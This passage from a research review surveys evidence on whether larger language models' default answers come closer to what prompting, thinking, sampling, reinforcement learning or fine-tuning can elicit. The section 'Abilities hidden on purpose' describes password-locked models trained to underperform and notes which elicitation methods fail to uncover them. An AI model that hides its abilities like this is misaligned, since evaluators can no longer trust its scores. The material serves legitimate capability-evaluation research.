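The distance is 1.9 in the 4B Gemma model, 1.7 in both the 12B and the 27B, 2.5 in GPT-5 and 3.0 in Gemini 3 Pro. (It is 2.9 in the 1B model, but that figure is based on fewer than 20 recalled facts.) On this scale, recall is no closer to storage in the frontier models than in Gemma, and the ceiling could explain the entire decline in the absolute gap. But the correction is sensitive to small errors near 100%. If Gemini 3 Pro's storage rate were off by one percentage point, its distance would change by 0.4 to 0.8.

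GPT-5 and Gemini 3 think before answering by default, so the figures without thinking also understate how well the newest models recall facts for most users. With thinking on, the gap is 11 or 12 points. Thinking recovered 64% of the facts that GPT-5 had stored but could not recall directly, and 58% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Step-by-step prompting recovered only 21% in the 27B Gemma model and 4% in the 1B. The Gemma 3 models are smaller, but they also had no special training in how to think. The prompting made most Gemma models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less consistent.

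Thinking helps even with questions that need no reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues argue that this is because the extra text helps the model retrieve what it has stored. For example, a model asked to name a club might first write down what it can about the early years of Oasis in Manchester, and those details make the right name more likely to follow. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of stored facts that direct answers had missed, but at most 20% of facts that had failed the storage test.

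### A lenient test and a strict one

A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly, which enlarges the gap. Suppose that a model passes each task or question for 80% of facts, and that the results are independent. It would count as storing $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$ of the facts and knowing $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of them, a gap of 55 points, even though the article's opening had not helped it at all. The gap would be 36 points at a pass rate of 20%, 69 at 50%, and 18 at 95%, so the scoring rule alone can produce a gap that rises and then falls as the pass rate increases. Results on questions about the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion is smaller than in this example.

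GPT-5 correctly answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it stored and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. The rule that all four answers must be correct therefore gives it a relative gap of 35%, compared with 17% if only the direct questions counted. Changing the wording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons, so the direction of a question matters more than its phrasing.

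The difficulty with reverse questions is called the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. Calderon and colleagues found that this problem largely disappears when the question comes with four answer options. With those options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. The models evidently store the link between the two names in both directions, and can recognize the right name but often can't produce it unaided.

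The storage test can be wrong in both directions. A model given a hundred words about a band may guess the bassist without having stored the fact, though the researchers filtered out facts that looked easy to guess. The test also misses some stored facts. GPT-5-mini, with thinking, could answer questions about 3.2% of the facts it had failed to complete, the highest share of any model. The 50% pass mark matters less, because even when a model had to be right 99% of the time, the frontier models still counted as storing almost all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger part of their errors.

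### The facts that larger models add

The gap between storage and recall is widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro stores 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalls 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. So it stores but doesn't directly recall about 15% of all the popular facts and 35% of all the obscure ones.

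This limits what we can learn from a fixed list. A model that already stores 98% of the list has few facts left to store from it, but a larger model may still store facts rarer than any in the benchmark, such as the staff of a small museum. If the pattern within the list continues beyond it, those facts would be the hardest to recall. The relative gap on the Wikipedia list could then keep shrinking while the number of stored but unrecalled facts rises. The gap would be growing in breadth, which would fit the finding by Huang and colleagues that extra width mostly benefits rare tasks. Nobody seems to have run the storage and knowledge tests on a list long and obscure enough to check this.

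### Answers that a model never gives

Calderon and colleagues looked only at outputs. An older approach reads the network's internal activity directly, which can in principle reveal facts that no prompt has yet brought out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and scored how well the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. For one question,

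$$K = \frac{\text{number of (right, wrong) pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{number of such pairs}}.$$

The researchers calculated $K$ with two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer itself or of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activity.

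One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Its probabilities ranked three of eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The probe did better than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, with an average relative gap of 40%. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked every pair of answers correctly even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, which limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

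These results can't show a trend with size, because all three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Larger ones would have cost too much to test. Model families can differ widely even at nearly the same size. The relative gap was 57% in Gemma 2 9B and only 14% in Llama 3 8B. Anyone comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of scale. The percentages compare ranking scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of facts in the table above.

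In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several sizes of OLMo 2, a model family whose developers have published the entire training text. They wrote multiple-choice questions about material that the models had definitely seen. On facts from the web, the 7B model chose the right answer 70.1% of the time, while a probe scored 83.3%, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 8 points at 13 billion parameters, and at 32 billion the model scored 2 points higher than the probe. Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows with scale.

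Relying heavily on this trend would be a mistake because it depends on the prompt. When five sample questions came first, the differences were 5, 8 and 5 points, with no trend. A model also can't express more than it stores, so a negative gap means that the probe missed something. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found that probes separated known from unknown facts less well in larger models, scoring 0.953 for an 8B model, 0.923 for a 12B and 0.890 for a 31B, where 0.5 is chance. That is only three models from two families, but if probes do get worse with size, a gap measured with them will appear to close even when the model's recall hasn't changed.

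Probes can also make knowledge look more deeply hidden than it is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question and so scored 50%. The difference between its output probabilities for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid cases well, with a score of 0.887. Measuring that difference didn't require looking inside the network.

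### Grammar, where the gap narrows

The pattern is different for grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests models on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, as in "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out". In the direct test, the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the chat test, it gets both sentences and must reply with the number of the grammatical one. The gap is direct-test accuracy minus chat-test accuracy.

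For the seven languages with the most text on the web, including English, Russian and Spanish, the gap in the Gemma 3 base models shrinks from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. Much of the gap in the smaller models may come from the question format, which is unfamiliar to base models. In the post-trained versions, the gap is smaller but also shrinks with scale, from 0.228 to 0.038. For the languages with the least text, the gap hardly changes (0.035 to 0.047), because the models do little better than chance on the direct test and have almost no knowledge to recall.

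The other model families agree only in part. This table gives the gap in percentage points for post-trained models, averaged over all 101 languages.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Gap at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 13.3, 8.9, 5.8, 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 9.2, 11.6, −3.2, −6.2 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 21.3, 20.6, 21.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30 | 20.1, 16.4, 21.3, 27.5, 6.5, 9.5 |
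| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 35 | 20.0, 16.2, 10.7, 5.5, 2.0 |

The gap closes steadily in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. It doesn't close in Llama 3, though that family stops at 8 billion parameters. In Qwen 3, it widens up to 8 billion parameters and then shrinks. The negative gaps in Gemma 4 arise partly because post-training lowered accuracy on the direct test, from 85.6% to 76.1% in the largest model. That model's chat accuracy is still 3 points below its base model's direct score.

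### Why facts and grammar might differ

The simplest explanation is that models learn most of the grammar at a smaller size than they learn most of the facts. Nearly every English sentence gives a model practice in making verbs agree with their subjects, and one rule covers millions of sentences. The smallest Gemma 3 base model already prefers the grammatical sentence in 98.7% of the English pairs, and the largest does in 99.2%. With so little left to learn, almost any improvement in the chat answers narrows the gap. The smallest Gemma 3 model stores only 14% of the Wikipedia facts, so there are many more to store between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and recall must grow as fast as storage to keep the gap from widening. On this account, grammar and facts follow the same curve, but facts reach each stage at a larger model size. The frontier models, which store 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts,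 have reached the stage where the gap shrinks for facts too.

Other measurements support the idea that facts need more parameters than skills do. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, compared 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters and found that scores for memorized facts rose about twice as steeply with size as scores for language skills. Some of that difference may come from the tests, since several of the language tasks offer two options, so guessing gets half of them right and leaves less room for improvement. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that, in models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters was a better predictor of how many facts a model held than the number in use, as one would expect if facts take up storage space. It also argues that developers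 have fit skills, but not facts, into ever smaller models.

How often a fact appears in training matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. With $P$ for the number of parameters, $S$ for the number of scholarly works on the topic and $\sigma$ for the S-shaped curve used earlier, they fitted

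$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma).$$

Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models. In three of the four families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raised it by about 0.08. Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores many facts in overlapping patterns, so that a rare fact is a weak signal amid a lot of interference, and that larger networks have less interference. A fact could then be strong enough for a model to use in completing a familiar article but too weak for it to recall when asked a bare question. Models practice agreement rules so much that these rules would rarely be near this threshold.

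The tests also differ in format, which may explain as much of the contrast as the difference in knowledge does. In the chat test for grammar, the model sees both sentences and chooses one, whereas in the test for facts it has to produce a name. Models did much better on reverse facts once they could choose from a list, so a multiple-choice test of facts would probably show a smaller gap. A small model may also fail the grammar question only because it can't follow the instruction to reply with a number. Llama 3 1B scored 49.6% in the chat test, which is about chance, while its direct score was 71.0%. Part of the narrowing is therefore an improvement in following instructions. A fair comparison would need the same format for facts and grammar, and facts rare enough that even the largest model hasn't stored them all.

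## Do larger models gain more from better prompting, more thinking or fine-tuning?

How much a model gains from elicitation depends on how hard the task is for it, and only partly on its size. On easy tests, small models gain most because large ones already score near the top. On hard tests, large models often gain most. Even within one model family, larger models can therefore gain more on one test and less on another.

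### Thinking before answering

In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that some models solve far more problems if they write out their steps first. The prompt contained eight questions with worked solutions, followed by a new question for the model to answer in the same way. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the method raised the largest PaLM model's score (540 billion parameters) from 17.9% to 56.9% and the 62B version's from 9.6% to 29.9%. The 8B version's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Small models tended to write fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

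Developers later trained reasoning models to write out their steps in response to a plain request, so most of what the special prompt used to add now appears by default. The gap closed because the default rate rose toward the elicited rate.

Qwen 3 models think by default, but users can switch the thinking off. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six sizes in both modes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without thinking, then with it. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems than GSM8K, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

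| Qwen 3 size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7 → 84.0 | 58.9 → 90.3 | 20.4 → 21.3 |
| 1.7B | 83.1 → 90.5 | 80.7 → 98.4 | 16.9 → 53.1 |
| 4B | 90.8 → 95.2 | 90.5 → 99.3 | 35.7 → 67.5 |
| 8B | 93.2 → 95.9 | 81.1 → 100 | 47.4 → 72.9 |
| 14B | 94.6 → 95.5 | 94.4 → 99.3 | 62.6 → 76.1 |
| 32B | 94.2 → 95.4 | 92.5 → 100 | 65.2 → 81.8 |

In mathematics, thinking now helps the smallest model most, the reverse of the result from 2022. On TruthfulQA it adds almost nothing at 0.6B, 36 points at 1.7B and about 17 at 32B. The TruthfulQA figures are less reliable, because Faghih and colleagues scored 343–388 questions per model without thinking but only 226–293 with it, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, thinking changed the score by less than 2 points at every size. (It did help the frontier models recall facts from Wikipedia.)

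Differences in training probably explain much of the reversal. Qwen's developers taught the smaller models to reason partly by having them imitate larger ones, whereas PaLM 8B had no such training. Thinking in the 0.6B Qwen model may therefore rely on an ability added in post-training.

Larger models can also make better use of more thinking. *Kinetics* (2025) compared ways to allocate limited compute and found that only the 14B and 32B Qwen 3 models benefited from reasoning longer than 10,000 tokens. With the 1.7B and 4B models, the extra compute was better used to switch to a larger model. A test that holds every model to the same short reasoning limit may therefore underestimate what the largest ones can do.

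A one-sentence instruction can close the gap even in a frontier model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) scored how well models hold back from giving advice. GPT-5 scored 5.91 by default, below comparable models at 8.0–8.9, but 9.32 when told explicitly to show restraint. Scores from other judging models also improved with the instruction, though the most conservative estimate of the gain was only about 1.5 points. GPT-5 could evidently hold back but often didn't by default, which is a gap in propensity. The result doesn't suggest that the model's size caused this gap.

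### One attempt and many

A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its tenth. This is usually measured with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Majority voting is stricter because it counts only the model's most common answer across many attempts. Choosing that answer doesn't require knowing which one is right.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports MATH-500 results for seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an older model family that did not think at length by default. Its guided search used a separate reward model to score candidate steps or answers and choose among them.

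| Qwen2.5 size | One answer | Majority vote | Gain | Guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 15.6 | 76.4 | 44.8 |
| 1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 14.0 | 85.6 | 31.2 |
| 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 13.0 | 87.6 | 23.6 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 6.8 | 91.0 | 14.2 |
| 14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 5.4 | 91.0 | 10.8 |
| 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 4.6 | 90.6 | 8.2 |
| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 3.4 | 91.8 | 8.0 |

The gains shrink steadily as models get larger. Results from guided search overstate what the small models can do by themselves. The small models generated the right answers, but a separate reward model with up to 72 billion parameters judged which answers were right. Replacing the 72B reward model with a 7B one lowered the 7B model's score from 91.0% to 88.0%.

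The ceiling at 100% doesn't explain the whole decline. On the log-odds scale used earlier for facts, majority voting moves the 0.5B model by 0.66, the 7B by 0.43 and the 72B by 0.28. This is some evidence that a larger model's first answer is closer to its best. A larger model may also repeat the same mistake more consistently, which voting cannot correct. If a few problems are beyond every model in the family, the real ceiling is below 100% and the log-odds scale doesn't correct for it enough.

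On a harder test, the smaller and larger models gained almost the same amount. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) gave two reasoning models 32 parallel attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The 1.5B model rose from 30.0% to 53.3%, or seven more problems, and the 7B model rose from 56.7% to 76.7%, or six more. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that among models that also process images, those with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained most, if they followed instructions well. It notes that earlier work on text-only models had found no benefit for small ones.

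When $k$ is very large, a wide gap between one attempt and many may be mostly luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as $k$ grows, the measure ends up counting every problem the model has any chance of solving. On a test with four options per question, random guessing has a 99.99% chance of picking the right option at least once in 32 attempts.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because a long run can teach a model new abilities as well as elicit those it already has. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They fitted curves to the first 30% of each run to estimate each model's maximum gain on 500 new problems. For the base models, the estimates were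 7 points at 3B, 19 at 7B, 25 at 14B, 33 at 32B and 31 at 72B.

In this case larger models gain more, at least up to 32 billion parameters. The problems were hard enough to leave room for it: after training, the 72B base model still solved only 61% of them, and the 0.5B solved 7%. Tan and colleagues describe the progress of training with

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N},$$

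where $L$ is the share of problems that the model gets wrong, $C$ is the compute spent on this training and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. With one of their fits for base models ($K_{\max} = 0.135$, $N_0 = 13.1$ billion), ten times as much compute removes about 1% of the errors at 0.5B, 10% at 7B, 20% at 32B and 23% at 72B. The advantage of size is large at first and then levels off. Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B followed a curve of the same form.

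The training method may explain why small models learn so slowly. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the training algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In a group of eight, a model that is right 1% of the time has an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 83% for a model that is right 20% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that a copy of Qwen 3 1.7B that already had a fair chance of producing the right answer learned successfully, while a copy in which earlier fine-tuning had suppressed that answer failed completely.

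This dependence suggests that the training mostly amplifies what a model can already do, which pass@$k$ can test. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the score on one attempt should rise and the score on many attempts should stay the same. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found this pattern when Gemma 3 4B trained on its own solutions. On one set of logic puzzles, its success rate rose from 31.0% to 44.1% with a single attempt, but only from 78.0% to 78.8% with 32 attempts. The gap fell from 47 points to 35 because the default improved. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen 3 14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 points and lowered its score in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop would be a single problem on a 30-question test, so it is weak evidence that the training removed any ability.

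In other experiments, training did add new ability. After three rounds of training, the search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its GSM8K results with both one attempt and 32. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only made solutions the model could already produce more frequent.

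*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning expanded what a model could do only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Ordinary school mathematics doesn't meet the first condition because it is common in pretraining text, so gains there are mostly elicitation. Gains on unusual tasks may be new learning.

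### Fine-tuning makes abilities appear earlier

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence on how elicitation interacts with scale in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They asked whether researchers can use small models that score no better than chance on a task to predict when larger ones will succeed. They took checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured each checkpoint's strength by its pretraining loss $L$, its average error in predicting text, which falls as models grow or train longer.

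With a few worked examples in the prompt, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to a certain level and then began to rise. Snell and colleagues describe this with a flat line that turns into a slope:

$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B.$$

$B$ is the chance level, $A$ is the steepness and $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins. When they fine-tuned the same checkpoints on the task, the curve kept its shape but $E$ moved to a higher loss, which means that weaker models could now do the task. The more fine-tuning examples they used, the further it moved. With $D$ examples, the turning point followed

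$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants to be fitted.

To forecast the loss at which prompting alone should start to work, researchers can fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit this formula to the results and extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Using only 3B checkpoints, Snell and colleagues predicted that loss to within 0.1 on all four tasks they tried. They could forecast it from models with 4.3 times less training compute on MMLU, a broad exam, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 1.9 times less on a test of common sense and 2.3 times less on one of grammatical judgment.

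They also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that no model in the family could do yet. Llama 2 solved 0.04% of them at 7B and 13B and 0.16% at 70B. The fitted curve put the turning point at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Llama 2 has no model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

### How the gap opens and closes on one task

These curves imply a shape for the gap. Write $E_f$ for the turning point with fine-tuning and $E_p$ for the lower loss at which prompting starts to work. Leaving chance scores aside, the gap is

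$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \ge E_f \\ A(E_f - L) & E_p < L < E_f \\ A(E_f - E_p) & L \le E_p. \end{cases}$$

The gap between fine-tuning and prompting is zero in weak models, grows as models improve and then stays constant. It never closes in the formula because the formula has no maximum score. Snell and colleagues left the maximum out on purpose, since they were interested in where improvement starts. If scores are capped at 100%, the gap closes once both methods reach the cap. In this invented example, fine-tuning starts to work at a loss of 2.0 and prompting at 1.8, and each further drop of 0.1 in the loss adds 20 points to a method's score.

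| Pretraining loss | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| 1.9 | 0% | 20% | 20 | 100% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 40% | 40 | 100% |
| 1.6 | 40% | 80% | 40 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 100% | 40 | 40% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 100% | 20 | 20% |
| 1.3 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Real data from Qwen 3 show different parts of this curve on different tasks. Besides testing the effect of thinking, Faghih and colleagues asked each question in several wordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. Reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed 92–98% of the time that both versions had the same meaning. The models answered without random sampling, so only the wording varied. The table gives the share of questions that a model got right in at least one wording, minus its score on the original wording, with thinking off.

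| Qwen 3 size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.3 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| 1.7B | 1.3 | 20.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B | 2.6 | 27.3 | 5.3 |
| 8B | 2.4 | 20.9 | 3.4 |
| 14B | 2.8 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| 32B | 4.5 | 10.3 | 2.5 |

On SimpleQA, the gap is still widening at 32B, where the model got only 4.2% right with the original wording. On TruthfulQA, it peaks at 4B and then falls by more than half. On GSM8K, it nearly disappears by 32B. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the gap widens with size, narrows, or peaks in the middle.

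How this gap varies with model size is more meaningful than how large it is, because several wordings give a model several chances to be right, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording worked. Average accuracy across all the paraphrases was about the same as on the original wordings. Faghih and colleagues also let models write their own paraphrases before answering. On SimpleQA, this raised Qwen 3 8B's correct answers from 2.7% to 4.0% but its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%, so the method mostly made the model guess more often.

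The same sequence appears inside the networks. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen 3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate the word that follows the article. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an", and the 14B model chose it in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

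Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features (patterns of activity that stand for one concept) that represented the planned word. The 4B and 8B models had such features, but few were active when the models chose wrongly. Multiplying those features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not. The boost lost most of its effect when Hanna and Ameisen blocked the indirect routes through the network, which suggests that a feature for "accountant" doesn't raise the probability of "an" simply because the two words often occur together. The ability was therefore latent in the middle-sized models and part of the 14B model's default behavior.

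The ability to plan further ahead is less developed. When asked to complete rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time but seldom built the line to lead up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models toward a chosen word in prose, the models did some planning, and larger models did more. So the gap between latent and default behavior closes at 14B for simpler planning but is still widening for this harder kind.

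### Adding up many tasks

If every task follows this curve, what happens to the total? Suppose that elicitation lets a model do what would otherwise take more training compute, and measure the difference $\Delta$ in doublings. On a single task, the elicited curve is then the default curve shifted sideways by $\Delta$, and the area between the two is $\Delta \times 100$ points whatever the curve's exact form. If $n$ new tasks come within reach with each doubling of compute, the gaps of all tasks at one point on the scale add up to roughly

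$$\text{total gap} \approx n \times \Delta \times 100 \text{ points}.$$

The forecasts by Snell and colleagues suggest that $\Delta$ is at least about two doublings on MMLU and GSM8K. With $\Delta = 2$ and an invented $n$ of 50, the total gap is 10,000 points, equivalent to 250 tasks with a gap of 40 points each. The total stays constant if $n$ and $\Delta$ do, even though the gap on every individual task eventually closes. It grows if each doubling brings more new tasks within reach than the last, or if elicitation becomes equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

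On a fixed benchmark, $n$ must fall to zero once models have mastered every task, so the gap eventually closes. Nobody has measured $n$ across everything people might ask of a model. The work by Huang and colleagues on rare skills gives a reason to expect new tasks to keep appearing for a long time, since wider networks kept learning things that narrower ones could not retain. The evidence on $\Delta$ is mixed, because majority voting helps larger models less than smaller ones, while reinforcement learning helps them more.

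### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

The discussion so far treats fine-tuning as a way to draw out abilities a model already has, but fine-tuning can also teach new ones. Snell and colleagues do not determine which it did in their models. One way to investigate is to measure how little training is enough to produce the gain.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on only 29 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model. The 32B model recovered much of the performance that heavier training provides. The 1.5B and 7B models became better at predicting such reasoning text, but their performance improved only slightly or got worse, so they seem to have learned mostly its style. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a 32B model with an adapter that makes a rank-1 change, the simplest kind, to each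 weight matrix. This recovered 73–90% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model.

Twenty-nine examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so most of the ability was probably already present. But larger models also learn faster from the same data, which may explain part of their advantage. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that large models need less help than that small models have no latent ability.

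In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred 16-bit parameters take up 200 bytes, about two lines of text, which is far too little to store a new skill. The pattern held across model sizes and families. These percentages are shares of the gain from full fine-tuning, which may be very little in a small model, so the result is consistent with the failure of the 1.5B and 7B models.

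*Bits That Count* makes this idea measurable by calculating how much useful information a model takes from its training data. It adds up the model's prediction error on each new training example as it learns, then subtracts the error that remains at the end. In an invented case, a model starts by guessing on a hundred yes-or-no questions, with an error of one bit per question. If it answers almost perfectly after three examples, it has absorbed about 3 bits and must have known most of the task already. If it needs eighty examples, it has absorbed about 80 bits and was probably learning the task. In the experiments, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out the theory and adds a causal check, in which pretraining a model on related tasks made later training look more like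 elicitation.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method starts with eight randomly labeled examples and lets the model label the rest, for instance by marking each proposed answer as true or false. It then searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D),$$

where $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions (such as two different answers to one problem both marked true) and $\alpha$ is a weight. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on its own labels. No correct answers enter the process, so the training cannot teach them.

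Plain prompting of the base models was often no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, the unsupervised method did somewhat worse than training on correct labels with an 8B Llama model and about equally well with a 70B one. Wen and colleagues were suspicious enough of this to delete the labels from the files and run it again, and one of them replicated it with separate code. In another test, the method predicted which of two blog posts was written by a man with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. The TruthfulQA comparison is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two model sizes on one task, but it fits the idea that a larger model understands the concept better and needs less outside guidance to apply it.

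The method fails when nothing about the task suggests the intended concept. Wen and colleagues tested it with an invented judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the model did no better than chance. A model can therefore have an ability that can't be elicited until someone specifies what they want.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows exactly what hidden abilities an ordinary model has, but researchers can build models with a known hidden ability and check which methods uncover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some with a different password.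 Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning based on scores of the model's attempts still often worked, but less reliably.

Prompting does worse on models trained to hide abilities. *The Elicitation Game* used a more robust way of hiding them. Prompting could recover the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering the network's internal activity could not. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked. This is a reason to trust a low score more after fine-tuning than after prompting alone. However, these locks were themselves created by training, so further training may undo them more easily than it would uncover an ability the model had never shown.

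Good demonstrations become scarce once a model is better at a task than the people testing it. This is most likely with the largest models, so measurements of the gap are most likely to be too low for those models.

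## What does it show when larger models do worse?

On some tasks larger models score lower than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. This alone doesn't show that the gap widens, even though the larger model presumably knows more than its score suggests, because the score measures only the default rate $d$. The gap widens only if the elicited rate $e$ holds up while $d$ falls, which requires the larger model to have the ability and some change of prompt to bring it out.

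Suppose a small model solves 70% of a set of problems by default and a large one solves 50%. The best prompt anyone finds raises the small model's score to 75%. If the same effort at prompting raises the large model's score to 90%, the absolute gap is 5 points for the small model and 40 for the large one. If no prompt raises the large model's score above 50%, it has no measured gap and may just be worse at the task. The small model's score can also be misleading. On a test where the right answer is always "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without understanding any of the questions.

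### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known collection of such tasks comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered up to $100,000 for a convincing example. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Entrants tried their tasks on GPT-3 models, and the organizers then ran them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to exclude tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none won a higher one. The tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

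McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models can do worse. The model can follow text it memorized in pretraining instead of the instructions in the prompt (a strong prior), or imitate mistakes that people often make in writing. It may also do an easier task that resembles the intended one (a distractor task), or be misled by solved examples in the prompt, even though they are correct.

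| Task | What the model should do | What larger models tend to do | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, typo included | Fix the typo | Strong prior |
| Memo trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Complete the saying as usual | Strong prior |
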